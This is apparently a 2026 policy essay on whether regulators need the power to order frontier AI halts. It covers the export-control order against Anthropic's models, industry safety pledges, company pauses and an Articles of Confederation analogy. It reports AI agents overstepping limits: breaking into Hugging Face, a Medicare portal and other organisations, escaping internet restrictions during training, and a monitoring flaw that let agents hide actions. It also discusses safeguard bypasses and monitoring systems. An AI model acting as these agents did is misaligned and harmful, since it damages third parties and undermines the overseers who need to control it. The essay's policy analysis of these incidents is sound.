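A senior White House official told Politico, in remarks quoted by the Atlantic Council, that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and had turned to export controls only as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the weakness or pause access. Officials also complained that they had asked for technical experts on Friday morning but that the experts arrived only on Sunday night. Anthropic answered that its staff had met officials online throughout the weekend.

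A source on the company's side said the government had given no earlier sign of a national security concern. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* quotes a source as saying that Anthropic immediately tried to identify the threat so that it could fix it. Anthropic said in a statement that the government had presented its evidence only verbally.

Each side also made a claim about what happened before the launch, and neither is well supported. One official accused Anthropic of ignoring the voluntary testing regime in the president's order, but agencies had until August to set that regime up. Anthropic says it worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release. Daily Sabah's source went further, saying the government had approved the launch, but Axios's source said only that the government had known about it and not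 objected.

Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) sent Lutnick a bipartisan letter on 18 June with questions that, if answered in detail, would settle much of the dispute. They asked when the government had first raised its concerns, whether it had asked Anthropic to pause or fix the model voluntarily, and whether it had shown the company its evidence.

The two accounts agree that officials asked Anthropic to take the models down and that it kept them running until it received a legal order. A few weeks earlier, it had quickly cut off the South Korean company when officials wanted it to, but that meant losing one customer. On 12 June, officials wanted it to withdraw a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it considered the evidence for doing so weak.

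A defender of cooperation can reply that an unexplained 90-minute deadline was a poor test of it, especially since Anthropic improved its safeguards once both sides had examined the evidence. This largely explains the refusal, but if the weakness had been as dangerous as officials believed, attackers could have used Fable 5 while the two sides argued.

### What the speed of the halt depended on

The government stopped a hosted model worldwide within five hours of sending a letter. People who think existing powers are sufficient can cite this, and some officials seem to regard the episode as a precedent. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said companies now know there are "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path (S&P Global, 2026). One person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was a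 de facto licensing regime. The episode makes companies more likely to cooperate in future, but less voluntarily, because they will have the June order in mind.

The halt was fast because Anthropic obeyed. It could instead have kept the models running and asked a court to suspend the order. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He said that Lutnick relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially where people only send requests to a model over the internet. Anthropic might also have invoked the constitutional right to free speech, because courts have treated published computer code as speech. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on models and on access to them unprecedented.

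The House members also asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public-notice process for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler told the July hearing that the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to.

Because Anthropic complied, no court had to decide these questions before the controls ended. Nobody knows whether the threatened penalties would have made a more defiant developer comply, or whether officials would have turned to the cloud providers during a lawsuit. Anthropic also had an unusually strong reason to avoid a fight, because it had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A developer with less to lose, or more confidence in its legal case, might have resisted.

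### How well export controls fitted the danger

Officials had two worries, and export controls suited only one. They wanted to know who had received Mythos and feared it might reach China. Export law exists to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, so using it to control the distribution of Mythos at least fit its purpose.

The order's nationality restriction was poorly suited to fixing a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, which an American criminal could exploit as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have complied while still serving every American user and leaving the weakness in place. Its American employees could also have lawfully kept using both models inside the company. The order was therefore too narrow to remove the danger officials described, even though in practice it cut off far more people than the danger required.

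The Atlantic Council makes the related criticism that export controls normally target defined uses, such as building a weapon, but the department suspended a whole service for all foreign nationals. One of the rules behind the letter concerns technology that foreign military intelligence might use. The House members asked what facts supported a finding that this might happen.

The excess harmed people who had nothing to do with the dispute. According to Maldonado, British lawmakers said hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline. She expects careful customers to split their work among several suppliers and hesitate to build American models into critical operations. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) warned in August that unpredictable suspensions would push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled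 after the suspension, although share prices are weak evidence of what customers will do.

### The missing standard

In his letter of 12 June, Lutnick gave Anthropic no test for whether Fable 5 was safe enough to return. Officials told the company in later talks that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. They eventually accepted a solution well short of the unbreakable safeguards they had reportedly demanded. Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

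It is also hard to tell how serious the weakness was. Anthropic tested eight other models, including several of its own older ones, and says all eight could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to what the report contained. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

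Officials maintained that the weakness unlocked dangerous capabilities. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a telephone call. Without a published evaluation, outsiders can't check whether officials saw something Anthropic's tests missed, and other developers can't tell which weaknesses would prompt a similar letter. In August the five senators asked the administration for its criteria for imposing and lifting restrictions, and for a process giving companies notice, a chance to submit technical evidence and a way to appeal.

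In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. It objected to how the government had used its power in this case. It has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring each method of bypassing safeguards on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily it can be found. A method that gave users nothing beyond what weaker models already offered would score low on the first point.

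### Whether something narrower would have worked

Maldonado argues that the government should have treated the weakness the way the software industry treats security flaws. Officials would have told Anthropic about it confidentially, given the company a fixed period to repair it, and escalated only if the repair failed. Even then, they could have required extra safeguards on the affected function or limited the most capable model to approved customers. The settlement included both kinds of measure, which she takes as proof that narrower options existed.

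This argument has a timing problem, because Anthropic needed up to two weeks to develop the new classifier, and officials who feared an attack that weekend could not have relied on it. Limiting Mythos 5 to approved customers, by contrast, required no new technology, because Anthropic was already distributing it that way. For Fable 5, the company could perhaps have sent a much wider range of security-related requests to an older model until the new classifier was ready, as it now does with requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. Many legitimate users would have received worse answers to those requests for a while but kept the rest of the service.

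The government did offer something like this choice. Herrera and Nolan report that officials demanded on Friday that Anthropic either fix the weakness or remove the models. But Anthropic had only 90 minutes and, by its own account, no details of the threat. When the deadline passed, officials turned to a legal power that let them restrict access by nationality. They would have needed a different law to order Anthropic to fix the weakness, or to suspend only the affected function until it had done so.

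## Whether AI companies will stop when asked

A regulator would have little need for the power to make developers stop if they reliably did so whenever a model proved dangerous. Anthropic kept Fable 5 running until it received a legal order, which counts against relying on cooperation, but that was a single dispute under unusual pressure. Companies have publicly promised to stop under certain conditions, and in the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended parts of their work without being ordered to.

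### What companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to define a level of risk it would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. This is probably still the industry's plainest collective promise to stop. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. Although the signatories promised to be open about how they did this, no outside body had the job of checking.

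Companies put these promises into their own safety policies, which they can rewrite. Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework when its models approached or reached the framework's critical thresholds. A rewrite doesn't have to weaken a policy, and the changes OpenAI described in August added monitoring and security. Still, a developer that finds a promise too burdensome can change it, and officials who were relying on that promise have no say.

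On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a two-page accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories and contents match, so both names evidently refer to the same document.

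The signatories accepted four layers of control. Each company must "implement robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models", alignment meaning that a model behaves as its developer intends. An internal team must make sure the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator must assess them independently, and an independent board committee must receive the reports and see that problems get fixed. None of the four layers requires a company to pause or withdraw a model, even when a government asks. A company could keep a model in use while repairing a fault and still honour the accord in full.

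Compliance depends mainly on the outside auditor. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that each company picks its own auditor and that the auditor needs no government licence, which Cato regards as an advantage. The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". The paper identifies one possible way to enforce it: because the promises are public, the FTC might punish a company for breaking them. But that would not cover a company that ran every audit and then left a dangerous model online, because the company would have kept its promises.

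Cato also criticises the accord for leaving open when the government may intervene, on what grounds and with which tools. The signatories said, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

Smaller developers have had even less guidance. Nolan (2026) reported in August, after a White House meeting with the leading companies, that Washington was keeping its rulebook for frontier models private. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have signed the newest pledge, Britain's Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted the ten principles for "human-centred" AI development after a meeting hosted by King Charles.

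### When companies stopped their own work

OpenAI's first large pause came after it traced the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents on 20 July. It stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

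OpenAI made all of these decisions itself, including the decision that its safeguards were good enough to resume. It complained that the pause was very expensive and delayed its research, and its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing alone. However, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on customer products, so it gave up much less than a company does when it withdraws a popular model.

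The September pause began with a smaller incident. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and a human reviewer started work on it three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

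Under a rule OpenAI had published in August, staff should pause the activity that triggered one of its most urgent alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It isn't clear whether the September alert had that priority. Mediafax reports that OpenAI later found other cases of agents reaching outside services by the same route, and that the monitoring system had rated the severity of some of them too low.

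OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and announced that it had paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, noted that this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since it tightened its security in August. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the start of the pause to 20 September. OpenAI's wording suggests that it stopped only the affected run at first and extended the pause to its other work within five days.

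OpenAI has also held back a finished product. On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI decided this before anyone outside the company depended on the model. How quickly it acted after the tests is not public, and the test results are known outside the company only through the press.

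Anthropic's halts were narrower. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April. In mid-August it argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that Anthropic relied on its own 186-page risk report. A month after the July disclosure, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that Anthropic had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The two positions are compatible, because a company can suspend some training environments without pausing a whole model, but outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's own account of both.

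The closest outside look came from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety. Each sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and required them to use its devices. Their findings included a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The review ended before the September incident, so it could not independently check the decision to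 resume in October.

These halts are good evidence that companies will stop when they see a danger themselves. But as far as is publicly known, no government had asked for any of them, and none involved withdrawing a model that customers were already using. Officials need cooperation most when they believe a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees. There is much less evidence about that situation, and it is mixed. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest, while Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5.

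### The Medicare portal

A government can't ask a company to stop something the government doesn't know about. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian authorities found evidence that it had reached patients' records.

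OpenAI identified the incident on 11 August, during a review of past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government 30 days later, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. In the email, OpenAI offered a briefing and described how a model had got the server to carry out its instructions.

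The government caused some of the delay that followed. Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

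An earlier warning would have come too late to stop this agent, which had long finished its task, but it would have let Australia secure the portal sooner and ask whether similar agents were still running. That question was reasonable, because OpenAI's next incident came only ten days after the email.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and called the response "not good enough". He said the company had learnt to notify people even when it had only partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he also supported mandatory reporting of breaches. OpenAI has also asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing. Both proposals would give governments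 better information but still let the company decide whether to stop.

Besides the Medicare delay, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose that another group of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki. Evidence of the takeover emerged in early September. However, OpenAI reviewed billions of agent runs and by late October had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. Without that review, Australia might never have heard about the portal.

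### Why a company may carry on alone

A company can sincerely want the whole industry to stop and still have good commercial reasons to continue. In a hypothetical example, two developers, North and South, each discover that their newest models sometimes break out of test environments. Each can stop training for three months or continue.

The figures are expected profits in billions of dollars. If both companies stop, or both continue, neither gains an advantage and each earns 10 before the cost of accidents. If only one continues, its better model wins customers, so it earns 14 and the other earns 5. But a company that continues might cause an accident. This risk costs the company 2 on average and its rival 3, because an accident would turn customers and governments against AI in general. The results are as follows.

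| | South stops | South continues |
|---|---|---|
| **North stops** | North 10, South 10 | North 2, South 12 |
| **North continues** | North 12, South 2 | North 5, South 5 |

If South stops, North earns 12 by continuing and 10 by stopping. If South continues, North earns 5 by continuing and 2 by stopping. So North does better by continuing whatever South does. South reasons the same way, so both continue and earn 5, although both would have preferred to stop and earn 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

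Liability can change the outcome. Suppose each company that continues exposes the public to an average loss of 4, which the company doesn't normally pay. If courts make it pay the full amount, continuing while the rival stops brings in 8, less than the 10 from stopping too. Continuing while the rival continues brings in 1, less than the 2 from stopping. Both companies therefore stop. A weaker rule has a less certain effect. Suppose each company expects to pay only 2.5. North will then stop if it trusts South to stop (10 against 9.5), but not otherwise (2 against 2.5). In practice, victims may struggle to prove which model harmed them, and a very large disaster could cost more than the company is worth, so actual liability may well be too weak.

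Reputation works similarly, but only if outsiders can tell who stopped. Suppose customers would punish a company known to have continued, costing it 4. Both companies would then stop. If there is only an even chance of anyone finding out, the expected cost falls to 2. If South stops, North then earns 10 whether it stops or continues. If South continues, North earns 3 by continuing and 2 by stopping. Outside verification therefore matters in practice, because a company gets little credit for a pause that nobody can check.

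The two could also sign an agreement to stop, with a penalty of 3 for breaking it. Cheating would then bring in 9, less than the 10 from keeping the agreement. But they would need a way to detect secret training runs and someone to enforce the penalty. A third developer that hadn't signed could also take customers from both. Anthropic's February policy reflects this worry by making the company's willingness to pause depend on how far ahead of its competitors it is.

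In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold even after Anthropic said it saw no need to pause. This fits the example because the Hugging Face attack had made another accident both more likely and more damaging for OpenAI itself. If North's own expected loss from an accident rises from 2 to 6, North does better by stopping whatever South does. Companies are therefore likely to stop most quickly when a danger threatens their own business. They have less reason to stop when the harm would fall mostly on other people, or when they think officials have exaggerated the danger.

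### What companies can do that officials can't

The first argument for relying on cooperation is that developers, unlike officials, can monitor their models as they run. OpenAI's monitoring system examines a model's internal activity as the model produces each fragment of text, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems for investigation. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. A regulator would take far longer to learn of the problem, gather evidence and draft an order, even without an appeal.

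Developers can also stop activities that are hard to regulate, such as the training and internal use that OpenAI's pauses covered. OpenAI reviewed its research piece by piece, resumed the work it judged safe, and gave priority to safety research. An official would have needed the company's help to make those distinctions.

But companies aren't always the first to notice a problem. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. In September an independent research firm, Transluce AI, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange. Kahn reports that OpenAI didn't reply to questions about it. Companies can also be slow to halt a system after a prompt alert. The September run took two and a half hours to stop.

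The more serious argument for cooperation is that if every report of a fault may lead to a shutdown, staff have a reason not to report faults and managers not to look very hard for them. Security researchers may also hesitate to report what they find, knowing that Amazon's finding about Fable 5 led to a worldwide outage.

To see how strong this incentive could be, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company finds a fault that outsiders have a one-in-ten chance of discovering. If it reports the fault, the regulator suspends the model, which costs the company $50 million. If it stays silent and outsiders discover the fault, it faces the same suspension plus a penalty for concealment. The penalty would have to exceed $450 million for reporting to be cheaper on average. If auditors and protected whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to one in two, any penalty above $50 million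 would be enough. If the regulator instead normally answered a prompt report with a supervised repair costing $5 million, and reserved suspension for companies that hid faults, even a small penalty would make reporting cheaper at the original one-in-ten odds.

How much incentive companies have to hide faults therefore depends heavily on how a regulator uses its power. A rule that required a shutdown after every reported fault would do the most damage. But companies probably don't share everything even when nobody can shut them down. Australia had no law made for halting a frontier model, and OpenAI still waited 30 days to tell it about the portal. Fear of embarrassment, lawsuits or lost customers can keep a company quiet even when no regulator threatens it. The argument about incentives is stronger for searching for faults than for reporting them. OpenAI went through months of old agent activity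 at its own expense, and a company that expected to lose a product with each discovery might have searched much less thoroughly.

### Pausing together, and advice without a veto

Some proposals try to make cooperation more dependable without giving a regulator the final decision. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggests that developers agree to test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, and the other developers would be told and would pause related work. They would all resume once they had adequate safeguards. In the example above, North could then admit to a problem without losing its customers to South.

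The scheme could be enforced through public pressure alone, a contract, an auditor shared by all the developers, or a law. Public pressure is the easiest to arrange but does the least to stop a company from cheating. A contract would bind companies more firmly, but a promise to delay new models might look like an agreement between rivals to limit what they produce, which competition law restricts. Companies that had found no problem in their own models might also dispute the test result, since they would have to pause because of a competitor's problem.

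Leading developers have shown interest in coordination. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for common safety standards across the industry when he explained the company's first pause. In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Of these, Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, which it could do without waiting for its competitors. Altman promised to match that step.

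Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the fears behind the proposal a "distraction", and Trump dismissed them as a "sick conspiracy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord signed two weeks after the essay commits the companies to regular meetings on safety standards, but not to a joint pause.

Embedded evaluators have an advisory role. They can examine a model, warn the company and recommend a halt, but they can't order one. The voluntary reviews under the president's June order are also advisory. A false alarm from an adviser does less damage because the company can check it before shutting anything down. An adviser may also learn more than an inspector with a veto, because the company risks less by being open. Even so, The Straits Times reports that companies worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to competitors.

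An adviser's influence depends largely on who hears the advice. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed from their public summary, although they expect future evaluations to be more open. A stronger arrangement would let evaluators take urgent warnings directly to the board and the government, and require the company to give written reasons within a day if it rejected a recommendation to stop. This would make warnings harder for managers to ignore and inform officials of the disagreement while there was still time to act. But if the company still refused to stop, officials without the power to order a halt could do little more than repeat the request.

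## The argument from the failure of requisitions under the Articles of Confederation

Officials who can only repeat a request are in much the same position as the first national government of the United States. Under the Articles of Confederation, the constitution in force from 1781 to 1789, Congress decided how much money and how many soldiers it needed and sent each state a requisition, a demand for its share. The states had a legal duty to comply, but the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Articles of Confederation* explains that Congress could neither legislate for individual citizens nor enforce its laws. It couldn't tax anyone, and it had no lawful way to make a state pay. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison argued that such a system was bound to fail, and supporters of direct authority for AI regulators can borrow much of their reasoning.

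### How much the states paid

The states paid a good deal of the money Congress requested, though never enough. According to the magazine Financial History (2017), they met roughly 50% of Congress's demands in 1781 and 1782. A government circular of 1786, reproduced in the digital archive Documenting the American South, shows that Congress had requested $11,977,062 since September 1782 and had received about $3.45 million, or 29%, by June 1786. That percentage understates the states' compliance, because the total evidently includes $3,777,062 that Congress requested only in August 1786. Without that request, the share is 42%. About a fifth of the payments came as certificates for interest the government owed, rather than as coin.

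The coin that arrived between the end of 1783 and June 1786 covered the civil government's running costs but left only $39,032 for its debts. Foreign loans made up the shortfall from year to year, according to another circular in Documenting the American South.

Peace did not improve the states' compliance with requisitions. Dougherty (2000) explains in *The History of State Compliance* that the states were better able to pay once the war ended but less willing. The legislatures of New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the requisition of 1785, and New Jersey said it would not pay until every state had accepted a national import duty. In 1786 indebted farmers in Massachusetts took up arms in Shays's Rebellion, and Congress tried to triple the size of its army. Fewer than 100 men enlisted, according to Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays’s Rebellion, 1786–1787*. The governor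 of Massachusetts instead raised some 3,000 men with money from wealthy Boston merchants. Cain and Dougherty (1999) conclude in *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* that the states had enough resources to fund a national army but withheld them.

In February 1781 Congress sought an income of its own by asking the states for the power to levy a 5% duty on imports. All thirteen had to consent. Most agreed promptly, according to *Poverty and Peril*, a chapter of Andrew McLaughlin's history of the period. Rhode Island, which had less than 2% of the country's people, refused in November 1782, and its refusal was enough to deny Congress the entire revenue. The state lived by trade and complained that the duty would fall hardest on trading states, that the collectors would not answer to the state, and that Congress would become independent of those who were supposed to control it. Virginia then withdrew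 its consent. A revised proposal failed in 1786 because of New York.

### Why the states held back

Madison explained why states failed to meet requisitions in *Vices of the Political System of the United States*, notes he wrote in April 1787, before the convention that drafted the Constitution. He gave three causes. Any national measure burdens some states more than others. Each state, partial to its own interests, exaggerates the inequality or imagines one. And states that distrust each other may all refuse, even if each would be willing to comply as long as the rest did.

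Hamilton made the argument in public that December, in newspaper essays urging New Yorkers to support the new Constitution. In *Federalist No. 15*, he blamed the practice of making laws for states instead of for the people in them. A law without a penalty, he argued, is only advice. A court can punish a person, but it needs an army to enforce a judgment against a state. Congress's resolutions were therefore binding in theory but "mere recommendations" in practice. Each state would judge them by its own convenience, without knowing the country's circumstances, and the states that had paid most would soon ask why they should do more than the others.

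In *The Federalist 16*, Hamilton predicted that sending an army against one state would start a civil war, because other states with unpaid bills would take its side. He thought it more likely, though, that nobody would fight and the obedient states would copy the disobedient ones. Congress would also struggle to tell whether a state couldn't pay or wouldn't, because a state could always plead poverty.

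Hamilton's most useful point for AI is that direct authority works partly by making resistance visible. If a national measure needs a state legislature's help, the legislature can defeat it by doing nothing, or by acting evasively and offering some excuse. But when national officers and courts deal with citizens directly, a state can stop them only by obstructing them openly, which is riskier and harder to justify.

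Hamilton was campaigning, so his account needs checking against the record. Dougherty (2000), in *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods*, models the states' problem with the economic theory of public goods, which benefit everyone, including those who don't pay. An army that defends New York, for example, also protects New Jersey. His model predicts that typically no more than one state would contribute. States actually paid far more. Dougherty's *Collective Action Under the Articles of Confederation* attributes the difference to local gains, finding from data on troop movements and on who held federal debt that states contributed when they benefited from doing so. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) reaches a similar conclusion about the soldiers states supplied. With one important caveat, the pattern fits self-interest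 better than a sense of duty to the Union. The AI companies' pauses and refusals in 2026 also fit self-interest better than duty.

The economist Russell Sobel doubts that the record of requisitions was poor. Sobel (1999), in *In Defense of the Articles of Confederation and the Contribution Mechanism*, argues that requisitions should be compared with other ways of raising money at the time. By his account, Congress collected a larger share of what it requested from the states than the states, or the new federal government after 1789, collected of their own taxes. Dougherty (2001), in *Defending the Articles of Confederation*, replied that both sides needed different evidence, on whether the country got enough of its shared national goods. In absolute terms, direct collection did well. Customs duties, the tax Rhode Island had blocked, brought the federal government about $4.4 million by the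 end of 1791.

Sobel's objection also applies to AI. The case for direct authority has to show that orders would work better than requests, not just that companies sometimes refuse requests. Whether orders would work better depends on the penalty for disobeying them.

### The argument applied to AI models

Nobody seems to have applied this reasoning to halting AI models in print. Commentators on AI policy do invoke the Articles, but usually to argue that separate state AI laws will fragment the national market, which is a different claim. The argument about halts therefore has to be reconstructed, and it might run as follows:

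1. A regulator without direct authority can only ask developers or cloud providers to halt a dangerous model.
2. Each company judges the request by its own interests.
3. Each company is less willing to halt if it expects others to carry on.
4. The regulator has no moderate way of dealing with a refusal.
5. A halt fails unless every company needed for it complies.
6. So a regulator that must be able to count on a halt needs the power to order one.

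California's officials can only ask developers to pause or halt a deployment, while the European Commission can do more than ask. Federal officials in the United States are limited to asking only where no existing law covers the danger.

The claim about self-interest is well supported, but it counts less against developers than it did against the states. Hamilton distrusted the states' judgment partly because they knew less than Congress about national affairs. An AI developer usually knows more than officials do about its own model, so its refusal may mean that the officials are mistaken. But officials may have intelligence about attackers that the developer lacks. They can infer little from a refusal until each side has shown the other its evidence.

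The problem of developers waiting for each other matters most when several models share a fault. If only one model is dangerous, its developer has nobody to wait for, although it may still worry about losing customers to competitors, as in the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to pause. If several models share the fault, Madison's complaint about unequal burdens applies. For example, if Anthropic was right that other models shared Fable 5's weakness, it could reasonably ask why it alone should withdraw its product.

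The fourth premise is the weakest. Congress could not use the courts against a state, but a government can sue a company, fine it or prosecute its managers. This only helps if a statute makes refusal an offence or gives a court some ground for an order. Without such a statute, officials may have to choose between making another telephone call and using a law made for something else, as they did in June. This difference between states and companies weakens the analogy but not the case for direct authority, because a regulator with the power to order a halt could enforce it through an ordinary lawsuit, which would be far easier than the war Congress would have had to wage against Virginia.

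### When one refusal is enough

The fifth premise is that partial compliance is less useful for halts than for money, which makes the argument stronger for AI than it was for the Confederation. A state that paid half its share still helped, because Congress could spend that money and borrow the rest. If only some developers comply with a request to halt, the regulator has no similar way to make up for the others.

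Suppose a model runs at three cloud providers, each with its own copy of the weights, and a regulator asks all three to stop. Each is 90% likely to comply, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all three comply is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so in more than a quarter of cases at least one provider keeps the model running. If the three were instead states that each owed a third of a tax, with the same odds of complying, Congress would collect 90% of the money on average and would collect nothing only once in a thousand times.

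The import duty is the better historical comparison, because it needed every state's consent. If each of the thirteen states had been 90% likely to agree, the chance of all of them agreeing would have been only about 25%. One or two refusals were therefore quite likely even among states that mostly favoured the duty.

The 73% figure assumes that the three providers decide independently, but persuasive evidence might convince all of them and weak evidence might convince none. If they always acted alike, the halt would succeed 90% of the time. If no two of them ever refused on the same occasion, it would succeed 70% of the time, so 73% is close to the worst case. These figures leave out Madison's third cause. If each provider waits for the other two to stop, the model may keep running everywhere, even though all three would be willing to stop together. A common deadline can solve that problem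 without a legal order if each company can check what the others did.

An incomplete halt can also have some value. If criminals use a model to write malware and two of its three hosts stop running it, those who don't switch to the third host lose access. Capacity limits at that host may slow down the rest. But if the danger lies in the model's own conduct, a single running copy may be enough to cause the harm.

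If the developer's contracts let it withdraw the model from every provider, a regulator that orders it to do so needs one company to comply instead of three. Even if legal orders made each of the three providers 99% likely to stop, all three would do so 97% of the time. The developer might still disobey the order, or a provider might ignore the developer's instructions.

### Companies are subjects of the law

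The obvious objection to the analogy is that a developer isn't a state. The American states had their own legislatures, courts and militias, and many citizens felt more loyalty to their state than to Congress. A company operates under the government's laws and depends on its courts, which can seize its property, so enforcing an order against it wouldn't risk a civil war.

This is a good reason to expect companies to follow orders, but a weaker reason to expect them to follow requests, since a company that breaks no law by refusing has little to fear from the law. Madison anticipated the point when he asked how likely ordinary subjects would be to follow state laws that were only recommendations. He was worried about the lack of any sanction, and sovereignty mattered because it made a sanction so hard to apply.

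The small number of companies is a better argument for cooperation. Officials can gather the leading developers in one room, which they couldn't do with thirteen legislatures meeting at different times. Hamilton also thought that members of a group cared less about their reputation because they shared the disgrace. If a company refuses to withdraw a model, everyone knows which company it was. However, each company also matters more when there are few of them. Many businesses and public bodies may depend on a large developer's service, and they may side with it against the regulator, much as Hamilton expected a large state to win over its neighbours.

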